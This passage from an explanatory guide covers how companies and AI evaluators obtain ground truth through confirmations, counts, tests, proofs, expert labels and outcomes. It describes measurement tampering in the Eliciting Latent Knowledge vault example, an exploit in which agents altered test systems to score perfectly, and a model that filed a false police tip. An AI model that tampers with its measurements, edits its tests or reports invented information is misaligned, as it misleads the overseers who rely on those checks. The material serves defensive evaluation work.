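The wording of the question affects how much the answer is worth. AS 2310 distinguishes three forms:

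| Form | What the company would ask the supplier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the details filled in | "Is your account 55208814?" | A busy person may say yes without looking |
| Positive, blank | "Which account should we pay?" | Fewer people reply, because it takes more effort |
| Negative | "Reply only if 55208814 is wrong" | Silence may mean that nobody read the message |

Suppose 60 per cent of suppliers ignore routine emails. A supplier whose details are right will stay silent, and so will 60 per cent of those whose details are wrong. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which makes it weak evidence that the details are right, although many companies treat the email as a safeguard. The blank form gives much stronger evidence, because a supplier who hasn't seen the thief's account number is almost certain to give a different one.

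A telephone call is also weak because AS 2310 treats an answer given only orally as no answer, so a careful company would follow up the call by getting a written reply from an address it already trusted.

Calls and letters require far more work than an electronic lookup, and the reply may take days or never come. The furniture company can limit the work by confirming only new suppliers and changed bank details instead of every invoice. If 50 suppliers change their details in a month and each case takes 15 minutes, the company spends 12.5 hours on them. When nobody replies, the auditor's rule is to follow up and then look for other evidence. Letting the pipeline treat a timeout as confirmation would be a serious mistake.

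Confirming the supplier's bank account does not establish what was delivered. The supplier can also confirm the amount owed, but it has an interest in being paid, so its word is better evidence about its bank details than about how many rolls it delivered.

### Wirecard's matching documents

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after years of largely consistent documents. Much of its reported profit depended on three partner companies. Wirecard said these partners processed card payments for customers it had referred to them, and paid most of what they owed into trustee-run escrow accounts in Asia.

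After the Financial Times questioned whether this business was real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019 to investigate. The results are in KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020). Much of the evidence matched, but each match had a weakness.

| Evidence | What it matched | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee's balance confirmations | Wirecard's ledger, with no differences | Wirecard had copied the balances into the ledger from these confirmations |
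| The partners' quarterly statements | Screenshots from the partners' systems, within a tolerance of 5 per cent | The partners were the source of both |
| More than 200 million transaction records from December 2019 | The partners' statements, to within 0.017 per cent | The records came from Wirecard's own platform |
| Scans of confirmations from two banks | Copies of account statements, apart from €1,000 per account at one bank | KPMG hadn't received the confirmations directly from the banks |

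Each quarter, Wirecard's accountants entered the balance the trustee had confirmed into the ledger as a single sum, without tracing individual payments. Comparing the ledger with the trustee's confirmations later could therefore reveal a typing mistake, but not that a billion was missing.

The €1,000 difference had a sensible explanation. The trustee had supposedly paid in that amount to open each account, so it belonged to the trustee and the bank left it out of Wirecard's balance. Small discrepancies with good explanations can make records look more authentic, since people expect real bookkeeping to be a little untidy.

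KPMG also received a list of 33 companies that were supposedly among one partner's customers in 2019, and found 32 of them in their countries' public registers. This showed that the 32 companies existed, but not that they had ever made a card payment through Wirecard.

KPMG's investigators visited the banks. On 4 March 2020, a branch employee at one of them said that the money was there for Wirecard. KPMG still wanted written confirmation sent directly to it by the department that handles such requests. The bank hadn't provided this when KPMG's report came out in April, which KPMG attributed to the pandemic. KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. It had seen no bank statements for about €1 billion that the partners had supposedly paid into the trustee's accounts.

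Wirecard's management drew a different conclusion from the same evidence. In *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), the company pointed to its contracts, invoices and balance confirmations, and said the revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. Its chief executive, Markus Braun, told journalists there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances", according to the NZ Herald.

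Within two months, the banks had contradicted him. The Philippine central bank's governor said that both banks had told Wirecard's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), that the documents attesting to the money were "spurious" (BloombergQuint, *No Missing Wirecard Funds in Philippines, Central Bank Says*). On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet, and that there were signs someone had given EY false balance confirmations to deceive it (Wirecard, *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed*, 2020). One of the banks said that Wirecard was "not even a depositor" (Fortune, 2020). The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, dates Wirecard's announcement that the money was missing to 22 June.

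One answer from the banks outweighed all the matching records because the banks' systems determine whether the accounts exist. But the answer had to come from the right person at the bank. In Inquirer Business' *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims*, the banks blamed rogue employees for the false certificates, and one bank said that a very junior officer seemed to have helped create its document.

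Asking for more paperwork can make things worse, because it tells a forger what to produce. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents KPMG had asked for, though he denied taking part in the wider fraud. An agent that asks the sender of a doubtful invoice for supporting documents gives a thief the same opportunity.

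The banks' answers didn't establish who had forged what. BTW Media reports that a Munich court later declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void without having to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged.

### Counting the stock

Someone can count the rolls in the warehouse, since neither the bank nor the supplier can confirm how many arrived. They should write down the count before seeing the invoice or the order, because someone who expects 40 rolls may stop counting when the pile looks about right, or may copy the number. The count should also go to someone who didn't place the order, so that a dishonest buyer can't change it.

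The check mainly takes staff time, and its timing matters more than it does for a bank balance. Counting 40 rolls at the loading dock takes a few minutes, but a week later some of them will have been made into sofas and can no longer be counted.

A late count can still help if the company knows how much it had before and how much it has used:

received = stock now − stock before + used since

Suppose there were 25 rolls before the delivery, the workshop has used 18 since, and 37 remain. Then 37 − 25 + 18 = 30 rolls arrived, and the supplier, who billed for 40, has charged for 10 too many. But only the 37 comes from the new count. If the workshop actually used 28 rolls and recorded 18, all 40 arrived and the bill is correct.

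A count can also measure the wrong thing accurately. In the American salad oil scandal of 1963, a company borrowed heavily against vegetable oil in its storage tanks. Inspectors who dipped the tanks found oil, but many of the tanks held mostly water with a layer of oil on top. The furniture company makes a similar mistake on a smaller scale if it counts rolls without checking how much fabric is on each one. A count also doesn't show whether the rolls are on loan or came from an earlier delivery that the company has already paid for.

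### Frozen sensors on flight 888T

A sensor can take measurements constantly at little extra cost. If each roll weighs 25 kilograms, a scale at the loading dock should show 1,000 kilograms for 40 rolls and 750 for 30. A second scale would guard against a random fault in the first, but not against an error that affects both.

The crash of XL Airways Germany flight 888T shows how badly this can go wrong. On 27 November 2008, two of the airline's pilots took off from Perpignan, France, in an Airbus A320 to test its systems before the plane was returned to its owner, Air New Zealand. It crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

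The A320 had three sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stops producing enough lift and the plane stalls. The flight computers use the sensors to keep the pilot from reaching that angle.

Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the plane without covering the sensors. Water got inside two of them and froze when the plane reached cruising altitude. The two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to Albright, a pilot who reproduces the BEA's findings on his website. Both angles were normal for level cruising flight, so the readings were plausible as well as close to each other. The monitoring system gave no warning that the sensors had stopped moving.

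Later in the flight, the crew tested the stall protection by slowing the plane down and waiting for it to activate. They did this at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual for such tests specified 14,000. The computers were still receiving cruising angles from the two frozen sensors, so the protection never activated. The third sensor was still working and set off the stall warning, but the pilots lost control while trying to recover, and the recordings stopped 62 seconds after the warning.

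Any majority rule would have accepted the readings of the two frozen sensors over those of the working one. The frozen sensors had the same design and had been through the same rinse, so a single mistake disabled both. A fourth sensor of the same kind, in the path of the same hose, might have made the majority larger.

A different comparison, between two figures for the plane's weight, did reveal the fault. One computer estimated the weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The frozen sensors made the first figure wrong, and the disagreement triggered a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. The equivalent at the loading dock would be to compare the scale with a hand count, which a badly calibrated scale wouldn't affect, but somebody would have to act when the two disagreed.

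The sensors weren't the only cause. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report, the crew had no training for such test flights and had to improvise after air traffic control refused their planned manoeuvres. The pilots were using the test to find out whether the protection worked, but left themselves too little height to recover if it didn't. A company that tests its safeguards with live payments takes a similar risk.

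Sensors need to be tested against something already known. The company can put a certified 500-kilogram weight on its scale each morning. It can also look for readings that stay the same when they should change, which can reveal a frozen sensor. Even a perfect scale measures only weight, so a thousand kilograms of sand would still pass.

### When an agent can alter the measurement

Errors caused by ice are not deliberate. The problem is harder when the system under test can change what the sensors show. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

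"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions and chooses one whose predicted video people like. One series might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and leave a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the two videos look the same, people can't tell from them whether the diamond is safe. Extra cameras make the deception harder, but an AI that searches for actions with good readings may find a way to fool those as well.

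To predict the video, the AI may have to work out what happens to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues asked how to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to tell people what the first part has worked out. The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases in which people know the right answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- One reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond.
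- The other predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

Let *t*(*x*) be the true answer in case *x* and *h*(*x*) the answer a person would give after seeing the readings. If people label only cases in which they are right, then *h*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) throughout the training data, and both reporters score perfectly. They differ only when *h*(*x*) ≠ *t*(*x*), for instance when the camera shows a picture. People have no correct labels to provide for those cases.

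In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but none met the group's requirement of solving the problem in the worst case.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues later tested easier versions of the problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four sets of text examples, one modelled on the diamond vault. Each example has several measurements of whether an event happened, and the task is to separate cases in which it really happened from cases in which something tampered with all the measurements. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most sets but fell well short of the best possible performance.

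Mallen and colleagues had more success in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They then used correct labels to train simple probes on the models' internal activations. In the Bob cases, the best kind of probe recovered 89 per cent of the performance gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on.

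This is encouraging evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe can sometimes find it. But the researchers had built in the errors themselves and had correct labels to start from. For a pipeline, the more dependable precaution is to take some measurements that the agent can't change. If an agent runs the warehouse and controls the dock camera, a person can test both the agent and the camera by occasionally doing a count on a day the agent can't predict.

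### Outside records that agents have written

A source outside one pipeline may contain another's output. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes how the model filled in a form there suggesting that it might have information about one of the killings, although it had none.

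Anthropic described the incident in an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm to the investigation. But Anthropic told the police only on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was almost 12 weeks after the model sent the tip. If the tip had gone into a case file in the meantime, another agent looking for corroboration could have found it, and it would have looked like evidence from a member of the public.

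The furniture company could run into this if it used a shared online directory of suppliers' bank details. Suppose the thief sends the same false notice to three of the fabric firm's customers, and each customer's agent updates the directory. A fourth customer then looks up account 55208814 and finds that three separate companies have listed it.

The company needs to know who can add to an outside record and what they have to prove first. A bank has to identify its customers before it opens an account, but a public tip form accepts whatever anyone types. The date of an entry can also help. If the directory listed a different account for the fabric supplier until the week of the notice, the three new entries are a reason to call the supplier.

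## Obtaining ground truth from tests, expert labels and later outcomes

A company can ask a bank to confirm who holds an account and have a clerk count rolls of fabric. It needs other methods to find out whether a program that an agent wrote works, whether a contract lets the company refuse a late delivery, or whether a shop that buys sofas on credit will pay for them. It can run the program or prove it correct, ask an expert about the contract, and wait to see whether the shop pays.

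### Running the work

Suppose the furniture company asks a coding agent to stop false alarms like the one on the varnish invoice, where the account number has hyphens that the supplier file leaves out. The agent changes the software, and a test shows that 40-17-3391 now matches 40173391. The test result is ground truth about that pair of numbers because it comes from running the software, not from the agent's description of it. But if the agent removed the hyphens and then converted both values to whole numbers, the software would also match 00173391 with 173391. Those could be two different accounts, and no test covers that case.

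SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from public software projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the patch counts as correct if it passes tests the agent can't see. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 issues, and 85.0 per cent of its patches passed. A language model then tried to write further tests that the agent's patch would fail and the project's own patch would pass. After this step, 58.2 per cent of the 500 patches still passed every test. So about 134 of the 425 patches that had passed at first, or 32 per cent, behaved differently from the project's own patch on some input.

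Some of those differences may be harmless, because a bug report doesn't always specify what should happen for every input. Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8 per cent of test-passing patches were wrong, and another in which 12.75 per cent of an older agent's 251 patches passed the tests but were wrong. The studies used different methods to find errors, so the higher figure doesn't show that newer agents write worse code.

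Project maintainers apply a stricter standard than the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025. Maintainers can reject working code for reasons such as poor readability, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would.

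Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and others check too little of what it asks for.

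### Inspecting where the work ends up

A test for an agent that changes records or sends payments can run it in a simulated company and inspect the final state. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), a study of simulated robots, names the two ways this check can be wrong. A phantom success is a run that gets credit without fulfilling the instruction, and a silent failure is a run that fulfils the instruction but gets no credit.

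A designer can look for both by trying the test on runs already known to be correct or incorrect. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used four kinds of run in *Veritas*, which the table applies to the timber invoice.

| Run | Example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct | Pays the timber merchant $4,200 once | Pass |
| No action | Stops without doing anything | Fail |
| Near miss | Pays $4,200 to an account with one digit changed | Fail |
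| Equivalent | Looks up the supplier twice, then pays correctly | Pass |

They tried this on 146 tasks from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and a bank. The tests were right on every run for only 89 tasks. On another 33, the tests accepted at least one near miss and caught an average of only 53 per cent of a task's near misses. On the remaining 24, the correct outcome left the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison, and on 23 of these it received full marks.

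The furniture company would face the same problem with the fabric invoice. The right outcome is no payment, but an agent that crashes when it opens the invoice also makes no payment. So the test should also require that the agent held the invoice and told a person why.

Other benchmarks had similar faults. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the tests for 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. One test for a data-loading task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined a task in which an agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Replies with the right totals got full marks even when Xiao and Cai reversed the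 answers about the budget.

The agent also must not be able to change the test. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100 per cent on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the tests ran on a system that the agent or its patch could modify, so the test results were another record under the agent's control.

Running a test usually takes seconds or minutes. Most of the effort goes into writing it, and models can't yet do this reliably without supervision. *Veritas* describes a system that writes tests automatically. On one set of difficult command-line tasks, the system's tests accepted only 45 per cent of the known correct solutions.

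A simulation also contains only what its developers put in it. A simulated bank can show that the pipeline sends exactly one payment to account 55208814, but not who opened the account at the real bank.

### Proving a statement and meaning it

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and definitions. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is established, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

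Whether the formal statement means what its author intended is a separate question. Suppose the company asks an AI to prove that a payment can never overdraw its bank account, and the AI writes:

for all natural numbers *balance* and *payment*, *balance* − *payment* ≥ 0

Lean accepts a one-line proof that the balance never falls below zero, because its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. The theorem is true, but it doesn't protect the company from overdrawing its account. If the account holds $2,000 and the company pays $3,000, the formula gives a balance of $0, while the real account is overdrawn by $1,000.

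Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found subtraction errors of this kind in published sets of Lean problems. Their software searched about 10,000 problem statements and raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases it proved a fault, such as a false statement or assumptions that nothing could satisfy. The collection includes several versions of the same problems, so these counts don't give an error rate.

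The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 let one command report success without the usual kernel check, and at least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Anyone who relies on an AI's proof should recheck it in a current version and list the axioms it uses.

Comparing a formal statement with its source takes judgement. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that splits both into objects, assumptions and conclusions. A language model pairs the parts and describes how they differ, and ordinary software turns these descriptions into a grade. The worst-matching part sets the grade for the whole statement, so one missing assumption lowers the grade even if every other part matches well.

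The researchers tested the audit on 300 mathematical problems, including textbook exercises and competition questions, each paired with a Lean version. Experts had labelled half of the pairs consistent and half inconsistent. By those labels, the audit raised 39 false alarms. The researchers then rechecked all 300 pairs against one rule, that the Lean version must restate the text and differ only in ways a reader can see at a glance. Under this rule, 29 of the 39 alarms were correct and the experts had mislabelled those pairs.

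Not all of these labels were plain mistakes, because the new rule was stricter than the one behind the original labels. Across the whole set, 56 of the 150 "consistent" labels changed:

- 36 Lean versions were equivalent to the text, but only by an argument.
- 12 relied on an assumption or a reading that the text didn't state.
- 8 were not equivalent to the text.

The clear errors were therefore about 5 per cent of the 150. In one of them, nothing could satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem was true but applied to no actual case. The group of 12 was more debatable. One text states that a certain kind of operator always has a square root, and the Lean version adds that the space is finite-dimensional, which the textbook assumes throughout. The experts accepted the addition, but the audit rejected it. The new rule is also the one the audit was built to apply, which makes the rechecked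 results more favourable to the audit.

Before adding the audit, Zhao and colleagues used the same system to produce a library of AI-written mathematics on methods for solving differential equations. Lean accepted 20 groups of theorems. They had kept earlier versions of 19 groups, and in 9 of these the main statement changed substantially before the proof was finished. Some changes fixed faults in the statement, and others weakened it. One theorem, about the accuracy of a widely used method, assumes a bound on the error in each step. Lean's approval is still correct because the assumption is part of the theorem, but someone who read only the theorem's title would think it proved more than it does.

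Programs can also have formal proofs. Ma and colleagues wrote a formal specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, for each of the 500 software issues. When they gave Claude Opus 4.8 these specifications, the share of patches that passed the tests rose from 85.0 to 95.1 per cent. The share did not rise when the model had to write its own specifications. In a separate test, only 56 per cent of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other language models, and the most common fault was covering only part of what the issue required.

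For the furniture company, proof best suits a short, very important rule, such as never paying the same invoice twice. Writing and reviewing the statement of the rule will probably take more skilled time than checking the proof, which a computer does quickly.

### Asking experts

Experts can answer questions that nobody has written down precisely enough to test or prove, such as whether a contract covers a late delivery. The value of their labels depends on how they are collected. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI trained experienced software engineers to look for particular kinds of faults and had five of them review each suspicious task. The engineers formed their own view from the task, the tests and the known solution before seeing the AI's analysis. They then gave a label, a severity rating and their evidence, and referred disagreements and doubtful cases for further review.

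Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, matched each question to a physicist who worked in that area. The physicist checked whether the question made sense and the official answer was right before judging the model's answer. This order is worth copying because it keeps a flawed question from counting as the model's mistake.

Across six physics benchmarks, the physicists traced 308 apparent model errors to their source:

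- 194 came from flawed questions or wrong official answers.
- 95 came from graders that rejected a right answer.
- 19 were the model's own mistakes.

One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was (√6/18)*P*, which is the same quantity.

These 308 cases don't give the error rate of the answer keys, since most were questions the model had apparently failed. The next table compares known flaws with the size of each set.

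| Set of questions | Number | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 (43%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 (26%) |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 (18%) |
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 (13%) |
| RuleArena Tax | 300 | 27 (9%) |
| realFP, a set of estimation questions | 529 | 5.5% suspected |

The four physics figures include badly posed questions as well as wrong official answers. They are minimums because the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong official answer that the model matched.

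Xiao and Cai describe the tax errors. A program had generated the official answers, but it ignored the form's instruction to enter zero if a subtraction gave a negative result. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and turned a $703 tax bill into a $387 refund, so a model that followed the form would have been marked wrong.

In another benchmark, Xiao and Cai found two errors that cancelled out. A taxpayer could claim $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for her father. The official program left out the taxpayer and counted the father twice, giving the same $4,000 total. Comparing totals would not reveal the errors, but the program would give no exemption to a taxpayer with no dependants.

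The 5.5 per cent comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which found that 15 models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. A faulty answer key could cause this, but removing the suspect questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 per cent, so wrong official answers weren't the main cause.

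A company can find some bad labels with little effort by looking for identical cases with different labels. In PolicyGuardBench, where each case is labeled by whether an agent broke a written policy, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical cases with conflicting labels. Either some labels were wrong, or the cases left out a fact needed to label them correctly. Like any consistency check, this search misses errors that don't produce a conflict.

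Careful labelling takes a lot of time. If five reviewers spend 15 minutes each on 200 disputed invoices, the work takes 250 hours. Using two reviewers, with a third only when they disagree, would take about 105 hours if they disagreed on a tenth of the cases. But the third reviewer would not see cases in which the first two made the same mistake.

Language models would be much cheaper, but they are least reliable where the company most needs help. *No Free Labels*, by Krumdick and colleagues, compared models' judgements with those of human experts. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, by Zhang and colleagues, models with no reference answer agreed with the experts mainly on questions the models could answer correctly themselves. If a judging model can answer 80 of 100 questions, its labels will be most reliable on those 80, but the agent under test probably makes many of its mistakes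 on the other 20.

It is better to have experts write reference answers and a model compare the agents' answers with them. If the company tests ten agents on 160 questions, experts write 160 answers instead of judging 1,600. They should still check a sample of the comparisons, since the model can reject a correct answer that is written differently from the reference.

### Waiting for the outcome

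Some claims can't be settled when an agent makes them. If an agent gives a delivery an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 1 March, the company will know on 1 March whether it came. One late delivery doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because the forecast allowed for a one in five chance of lateness. But if the agent gave each of 200 deliveries an 80 per cent chance, about 160 should have arrived on time, and if only 120 did, the agent is too optimistic. The company also needs to decide in advance what counts as an arrival, in case only 30 of the 40 rolls in a delivery come on time.

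Outcomes can be misleading labels. Suppose an agent inspects photographs of 1,000 finished sofas and approves them all, although 50 are faulty. Customers return 60 per cent of the faulty sofas, and 3 per cent of the good ones because they dislike the colour or the size. The company gets back 30 faulty sofas and about 29 good ones, so only about half the returns are inspection errors. Asking customers why they returned a sofa would separate the two groups, but it would not find the 20 faulty sofas that customers kept.

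A harder problem arises when the agent's decision determines which outcomes the company sees. Suppose 1,000 shops apply to buy furniture on credit, and the agent approves 800 and refuses 200. Of the approved shops, 40 fail to pay. The refused shops never get credit, so nobody learns whether they would have paid.

| | Approved shops that fail to pay | Refused shops that would have failed to pay |
|---|---|---|
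| The agent screens well | 40 of 800 | 100 of 200 |
| The agent refuses shops at random | 40 of 800 | 10 of 200 |

The company sees only the middle column, which is the same in both cases, so it can't tell whether the agent is protecting it from bad debts or turning away good customers. Without the missing outcomes, the share of all applicants who would fail to pay could be anywhere from 4 to 24 per cent. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem. They studied bail decisions, where the court never learns whether a defendant the judge detained would have returned for trial.

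The most direct solution is to approve a random sample of the refused shops, giving each a low credit limit. If the company gives 40 of them $500 of credit each, about 20 will fail to pay if the agent screens well, and about 2 if it refuses at random. The company would lose at most about $10,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second.

Past decisions sometimes contain a similar experiment. Suppose the company used to assign applications to two clerks at random. The strict clerk approved 70 of every 100 shops, and 2.8 of those failed to pay. The lenient clerk approved 90, and 7.2 failed to pay. If the lenient clerk approved every kind of shop the strict one did, plus 20 more, the extra 20 included 4.4 failures, or 22 per cent. This comparison estimates the failure rate for shops near the borderline, but not for the 10 in every 100 that both clerks would refuse.

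The company shouldn't pay invoices it suspects are fraudulent just to find out whether they are. It can instead investigate a random sample of the invoices it stopped by contacting the suppliers. Complaints also reveal some outcomes without an investigation, but suppliers are more likely to complain about being underpaid than overpaid.

Outcomes also arrive late. If suppliers allow 30 days for payment and wait two more weeks before chasing a missing one, the first complaint about a diverted payment comes after about 44 days. By then the pipeline has handled around 14,700 more invoices. The delay makes recent work look better than it is. Even if only 1 per cent of this month's sofas have come back so far, compared with 4 per cent of those sold in spring, the inspections may not have improved. The company should compare the two groups at the same age, for example 60 days after each sale.

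### Choosing a source

The table adds the sources that a company can consult outside its pipeline, such as banks, suppliers and physical counts.

| Source | What it can settle | Delay | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution's own record | Facts the institution decides, such as who holds an account | Seconds to days | Handling mismatches | The record is right but answers a different question |
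| Confirmation | What the other party knows | Hours to weeks | Staff time and chasing replies | The reply comes from an impostor or someone with a motive to mislead |
| Count or sensor | Physical facts at one moment | Minutes | Staff or equipment | A shared fault, or a measurement of the wrong thing |
| Running the work | Behaviour in the cases tested | Seconds to minutes | Writing good tests | Wrong work passes because the tests cover too little |
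| Formal proof | Every case covered by a precise statement | Days or more to write | Skilled work on the statement | The statement doesn't say what its author meant |
| Expert label | Questions that need judgement | Days to weeks | Expert time | Ambiguous questions and wrong answers |
| Later outcome | What actually happened | Weeks to years | Losses in the meantime | Missing outcomes and unrelated causes |

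It is usually best to start with the quickest source that provides evidence about the fact in question, and a slower source can then check it. For example, the company can test its credit agent now against experts' judgements of past applications, then see next year whether the experts were right about who would pay.

### When a source and a check disagree

Sources of ground truth can be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of coding tasks whose makers found 28 faults in their own tests and other materials. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked a sample of failures on five benchmarks and found that the scoring or the task was at fault in 15.3 per cent.

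As agents improve, errors in the expert labels account for a larger share of the disagreements between agent and label. Suppose an agent is wrong about 2 per cent of 1,000 invoices, the labels are wrong about 5 per cent, and the errors are independent. Only the agent is wrong on about 19 invoices, and only the label is wrong on about 49. More than 70 per cent of the disagreements are then label errors, and the agent appears to be about 93 per cent accurate when its true accuracy is 98 per cent.

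A company therefore needs a rule that doesn't assume which side is at fault:

1. Hold any action that would be hard to undo, such as a payment.
2. Make sure that the source and the check concern the same fact, at the same time and in the same units.
3. Get a new observation by a route that neither of them used. For a label, this could be another expert who sees neither answer.
4. Correct whatever was wrong everywhere it appears, and recheck earlier cases that relied on it.
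5. If nothing settles the matter, record it as unresolved, and don't count it as right or wrong.

The company should also apply the third step to some cases of agreement, because rechecking only disagreements can overstate how much an audit catches. If Zhao and colleagues had rechecked only the 39 apparent false alarms, they would have corrected 29 labels, and their audit would have seemed to catch 89 per cent of the inconsistent statements. But they rechecked all 300 and found that another 27 labels, on statements the audit had accepted, failed the new rule. With those included, the audit caught 78 per cent.

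## Deciding how many cases to check against ground truth

If a call to a supplier takes 15 minutes, confirming all 10,000 of the furniture company's monthly payments would take 2,500 hours, so the company can check only a sample. It has to choose which payments to check, and how many, based on what it wants to be able to claim about the rest.

### Why the sample needs cases that passed

Staff usually investigate the payments that a check has stopped. In the month when 200 of the 10,000 payments are wrong, a comparison with the supplier file stops 133 of them. Staff who review those 133 will learn that the alarms were justified, but they won't see the 67 wrong payments among the 9,867 that passed.

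Sending a case to a person only when models disagree also misses errors that all the models share. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of 1,000 items.

Ranking cases by risk helps reviewers find errors, but some errors remain among the cases that look safe. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked 46,479 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by how likely they were to be faulty. Reviewing the riskiest 20 per cent would catch an estimated 40 per cent of the major errors, and reviewing the riskiest 40 per cent would catch 63 per cent. Of 500 translations from the safest-ranked fifth, 1.8 per cent had major errors. A panel of language models labelled the errors, so these figures leave out any that the panel missed.

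### The rule of three

If a share *p* of the passed payments is wrong, the chance that *n* payments picked at random are all right is about

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Here *p* is 67/9,867, or 0.68 per cent. A random sample of 300 will contain two wrong payments on average, but about 13 per cent of such samples will contain none.

So a clean sample doesn't mean a clean month. To find out what it does support, set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

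*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 300 payments, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, or roughly 99 of the 9,867 payments. The "95 per cent" means that if the rate were 1 per cent or higher, a sample this size would contain no errors at most 5 per cent of the time. This is different from the probability that the rate is below 1 per cent, which also depends on what the company knew beforehand.

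| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed | Hours of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 15 |
| 1% | 300 | 75 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 750 |

The 3,000 cases in the last row are for a claim about the process, which would also cover next month's payments if nothing changed. If the claim is only about this month's payments, about 2,550 clean cases are enough to rule out ten or more wrong payments, because that sample covers a quarter of the total.

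The 3 rises with the number of errors in the sample, to about 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two. Two wrong payments in 300, the typical result here, are compatible with an error rate of up to 2.1 per cent, or about 207 payments.

These bounds assume that the company samples at random from a complete list of payments. The bank's list is better than the agent's log, which may leave some out. The bounds also assume that the labels are right. If calls expose only half of the wrong accounts, a sample of 300 with no errors found rules out error rates above 2 per cent, rather than 1 per cent.

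### Checking more where a loss would be large

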